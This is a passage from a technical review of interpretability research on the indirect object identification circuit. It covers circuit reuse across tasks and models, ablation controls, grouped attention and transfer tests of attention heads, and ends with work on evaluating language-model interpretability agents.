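Zhang and colleagues limit their detailed claims to this circuit and the extension they found. Their traces also come from comparing two partly ablated versions of the model, and the prompts with two repeated names show that ablation can itself create a mechanism. They therefore treat reproducing a model's errors as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

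## The same tests in larger models and on other tasks

Most of the results so far come from GPT-2 small and one kind of sentence. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the path-patching search on IOI prompts in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They found the same kinds of heads. Mover heads such as L15H14 and L16H15 copy the name they attend to, and inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name.

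In GPT-2 medium, the head with the largest direct effect on the logit difference was L19H1, a negative mover. It attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small suppress the right answer.

### A second task for the same heads

Merullo and colleagues then gave GPT-2 medium a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. With one solved example in the prompt, the model always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

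Many of the heads that copy names in the IOI task also copy colours in this one. Their queries depend on three other heads, L11H6, L11H7 and L12H15, which carry information about the object in the question. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

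Merullo and colleagues measured the overlap using the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. The two circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25, or 78%. The other seven are the three inhibition heads and L19H1, which are only in the IOI circuit, and the three heads that read the question, which are only in the colour circuit. The IOI circuit overlaps less with the circuits for some other tasks. It shares only 3 of the 18 components in a circuit for choosing a later year, and 4 of the 16 in a circuit for naming capital cities.

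The inhibition heads were active on the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. The researchers forced these heads and L19H1 to attend equally to the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only L19H1 raised it to 78.1%.

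The researchers had to know the right answer to choose the wrong colours, so this is not a practical way to improve the model. The gain from L19H1 is unsurprising, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence because they act mainly through the movers. After the change, the movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the IOI circuit.

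The two tasks share fewer heads in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, five are the same in GPT-2 large and none are in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL copy or suppress what they attend to on both tasks, so the roles recur more reliably than the individual heads.

Two tasks can also share components without sharing an algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did, by an average of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points depending on the search method. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLPs. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so shared MLPs cannot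 explain the 78% overlap they found. Their intervention also tested whether the movers respond to the inhibition heads on a new task, which a count of shared heads cannot show.

### Heads with the attention pattern of a name mover

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* looked for name movers in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. In each model, it selected the five heads whose attention at the last token most favoured the indirect object over the subject. It then replaced their outputs with averages and compared the effect with that of doing the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

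| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Change, selected heads (points) | Change, random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |

OLMoE was the only model in which removing the selected heads clearly did more damage than removing random ones. In Pythia, removing the selected heads slightly helped. The paper concludes that these Pythia heads merely read an answer that earlier layers have computed.

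The ablation does not establish that, because the heads were selected by attention alone, without an OV projection or a measure of direct effect, and some may not copy names at all. Other heads may also have compensated for them. Removing five Pythia heads with the attention pattern of S-Inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 33 points. Removing the supposed name movers as well lowered it by 53 points in total and reversed the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the supposed name movers did matter once the other group was gone.

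The comparison with GPT-2 small is also uncertain. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of the paper's prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3%, so something in the prompts or the set-up must differ. The three larger models do differ from one another, however. Removing previous token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points but raised it in OLMo and OLMoE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn against assuming that heads in other models fall into groups as neatly as those in GPT-2 small.

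Researchers have used path patching successfully on other tasks in larger models. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes a circuit with an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of heads of the same size. One of its groups of heads is absent from the circuit in Gemma-9B. Patching large models can still require too much computation, so *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) checked its circuits in Gemma-2-2B instead of Llama-3.1-70B. One of these circuits did better than the full model, which suggests that heads outside it suppress the answer, much as negative name movers do.

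### When one ablation removes several heads

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that how many heads a task relies on depends more on the model's type of attention than on its size. The study compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. Each Pythia head has its own queries, keys and values. In Qwen2.5, each head has its own queries, but groups of six or seven heads share one set of keys and values, an arrangement called grouped query attention.

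On IOI prompts, one ablation removed more than 80% of the logit difference in every Qwen model, while the Pythia models required two to five. On factual recall prompts that all the models in a family answered correctly, the Qwen models again required one ablation, while the Pythia models required between 50 and 135.

These counts are not directly comparable, because ablating one shared set of values in Qwen disables every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five highest-scoring heads on IOI prompts are L0H6 to L0H10, which all share one set of values, so the ranking may list the same ablation five times. That ablation disables half of the first layer's attention heads. It also reduces factual recall accuracy to 1.7%, which suggests that it causes general damage rather than disabling a circuit for names.

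Venkatesh found that ablating a random head in a middle layer did no harm, but this control provides little evidence about how fragile the first layer is. The two families also differ in training data and training method. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Name movers are relatively easy to test because a name in the IOI prompts is a single token. Claims about larger models often concern something less concrete, such as which operation a prompt asks for. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads that might carry such information in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using the versions trained to follow instructions. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons of numbers, properties of digits, dates and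 clock times. Quirke arranges the evidence as a ladder:

1. Necessity: zeroing the head lowers the log-probability of the right answer, mainly on one kind of prompt.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can identify the task or operation from the head's output.
3. Repair: after zeroing the head, restoring its original output at certain positions undoes the damage.
4. Transfer: moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model carry out the original one.

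A head can pass the first three tests and fail the last. Decodability is especially weak evidence, because random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of prompt at least as well as the selected heads did. Repair mainly shows where the head's output matters. Restoring that output at every position would undo all the damage by definition, so the useful comparison is between restoring it at the question's positions and restoring it at the answer's.

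### Clock times in Qwen

Quirke selected five heads in Qwen for clock-time prompts. Zeroing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, cutting its probability to about 15% of its original value. On other kinds of prompts, the drop was at most 0.486 nats.

The leading head, L0H0, seemed a good candidate for carrying the operation. When Quirke zeroed this head alone, restoring its output at the question's positions repaired 82% of the damage, but restoring it at the answer's positions repaired only 6%. The head therefore matters while the model processes the question, when it would need to register whether to add or subtract.

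Quirke then copied L0H0's output from an addition prompt ("What time is it … hours after …?") into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338. The effect was no larger when the operations differed, so the first increase isn't evidence that the head carries the instruction to add. Irrelevant answers also became more likely, including some in an impossible format, so the patch seems to have moved general information about the source prompt.

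Other heads that passed the repair test also failed to transfer an operation:

| Model and prompts | Head | Damage repaired from the question | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |
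| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 95% | +0.126 |

In the last row, the patch narrowed the right answer's lead over the source answer by 0.236, but patching from a source prompt with the same relation narrowed it by 0.279. The values near zero are harder to interpret because the model may need several heads to signal an operation, as in an AND circuit. Patching one of them would then have no effect even if it carried part of the signal. Patching all five selected heads for Mistral's date prompts also had almost no effect (−0.006), although the signal could involve other components.

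### Moving a name and moving an operation

A transfer test has to match what the head supposedly carries. If L9H9 is a name mover, it moves the answer itself, so its output from a prompt about Alice should promote "Alice" in another prompt. Its output from a different sentence whose answer is "Mary" should still promote "Mary".

A head that carries an operation should not favour any particular answer until later layers combine the operation with the numbers in the prompt. Suppose the source prompt is "What time is four hours after 6:00?" (answer 10:00) and the target prompt is "What time is three hours before 2:00?" (answer 11:00). If the patched model answers 10:00, the patch has moved the source's answer. If it answers 5:00, which is three hours after 2:00, the patch has moved the operation, addition.

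When both prompts contain the same numbers, a patch that moves the answer produces the same output as one that moves the operation. This is the case in some of Quirke's comparisons, where the source prompt asks for the largest number and the target prompt asks for the smallest. Quirke therefore also used source prompts that had the same answer but asked for a different operation. If these have a similar effect to the original source prompts, the patch has probably moved the answer or the general context. For a head labelled a name mover, the same result would support the label.

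The position signal in GPT-2 small is not a token either, but it does transfer between prompts with different names. When Wang and colleagues patched in S-Inhibition outputs from prompts about Alice and Bob, the position of the repeated name in those prompts determined whether the model gave "Mary" or "John" the higher probability.

### What the failed transfers leave open

A failed transfer is informative only if the method works when there is something to transfer. To check this, Quirke used a "function vector", a direction that represents a task, computed by averaging activations over examples of that task. Adding one to Qwen prompts that left the task unclear raised the success rate on comparisons from 0.267 to 0.800. But the same vector never worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, and the head tests also had to override an explicit request.

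The other check used a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction modulo 10, where only the last digit counts. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact signal for the operation in the residual stream. Changing that signal switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The other two runs formed no strong signal, so they provided no test of the method. Neither check shows that the method would detect an operation carried by an attention head in a large model.

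Quirke also tried to steer Qwen on problems such as $(a+b)\times c$. A direction in the residual stream clearly distinguished addition from subtraction inside the brackets, but adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate each way extends up to 10.9%. The result is weaker for one of the two ways, because the intervention hardly changed the output.

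The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type. Each type had 25 prompts, and Quirke reports most of the head results without confidence intervals. Quirke does not claim that these models lack a transferable signal for the operation. MLPs, directions in the residual stream or other groups of heads might carry one.

### A published circuit in an agent's memory

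Language-model agents can now run these tests, but their success on IOI is hard to interpret. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of published circuits, along with tools for inspecting attention patterns, activation patching and vocabulary projection, and had it work out what each component does. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with human researchers.

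Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results. It correctly listed the three name movers and the four S-Inhibition heads with their roles. It also named L1H4 and L2H2 as duplicate token heads, but they don't have that role in the published circuit. An agent that appears to rediscover the name movers may therefore just be repeating the 2022 paper. This is hard to detect from its explanations, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and usually avoided the paper's terms.

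Memory does not fully explain the agent's accuracy. When the researchers mixed the tool results with scrambled ones, accuracy fell substantially once the scrambled share exceeded 70%. With less scrambling, accuracy barely changed, either because the agent relied on memory or because it could still read the real results despite the scrambling.

The published labels can be wrong too. Earlier work had called L2H6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but Haklay and colleagues found that on ordinary text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They therefore propose a test that needs no published labels. It swaps the QK or OV weights of two heads and measures how much the model's predictions change, assuming that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. In GPT-2 small, swapping L10H0 with another name mover changed the predictions less than swapping it with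 heads from other groups. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instead builds its benchmark on InterpBench, a collection of models trained to contain known circuits.
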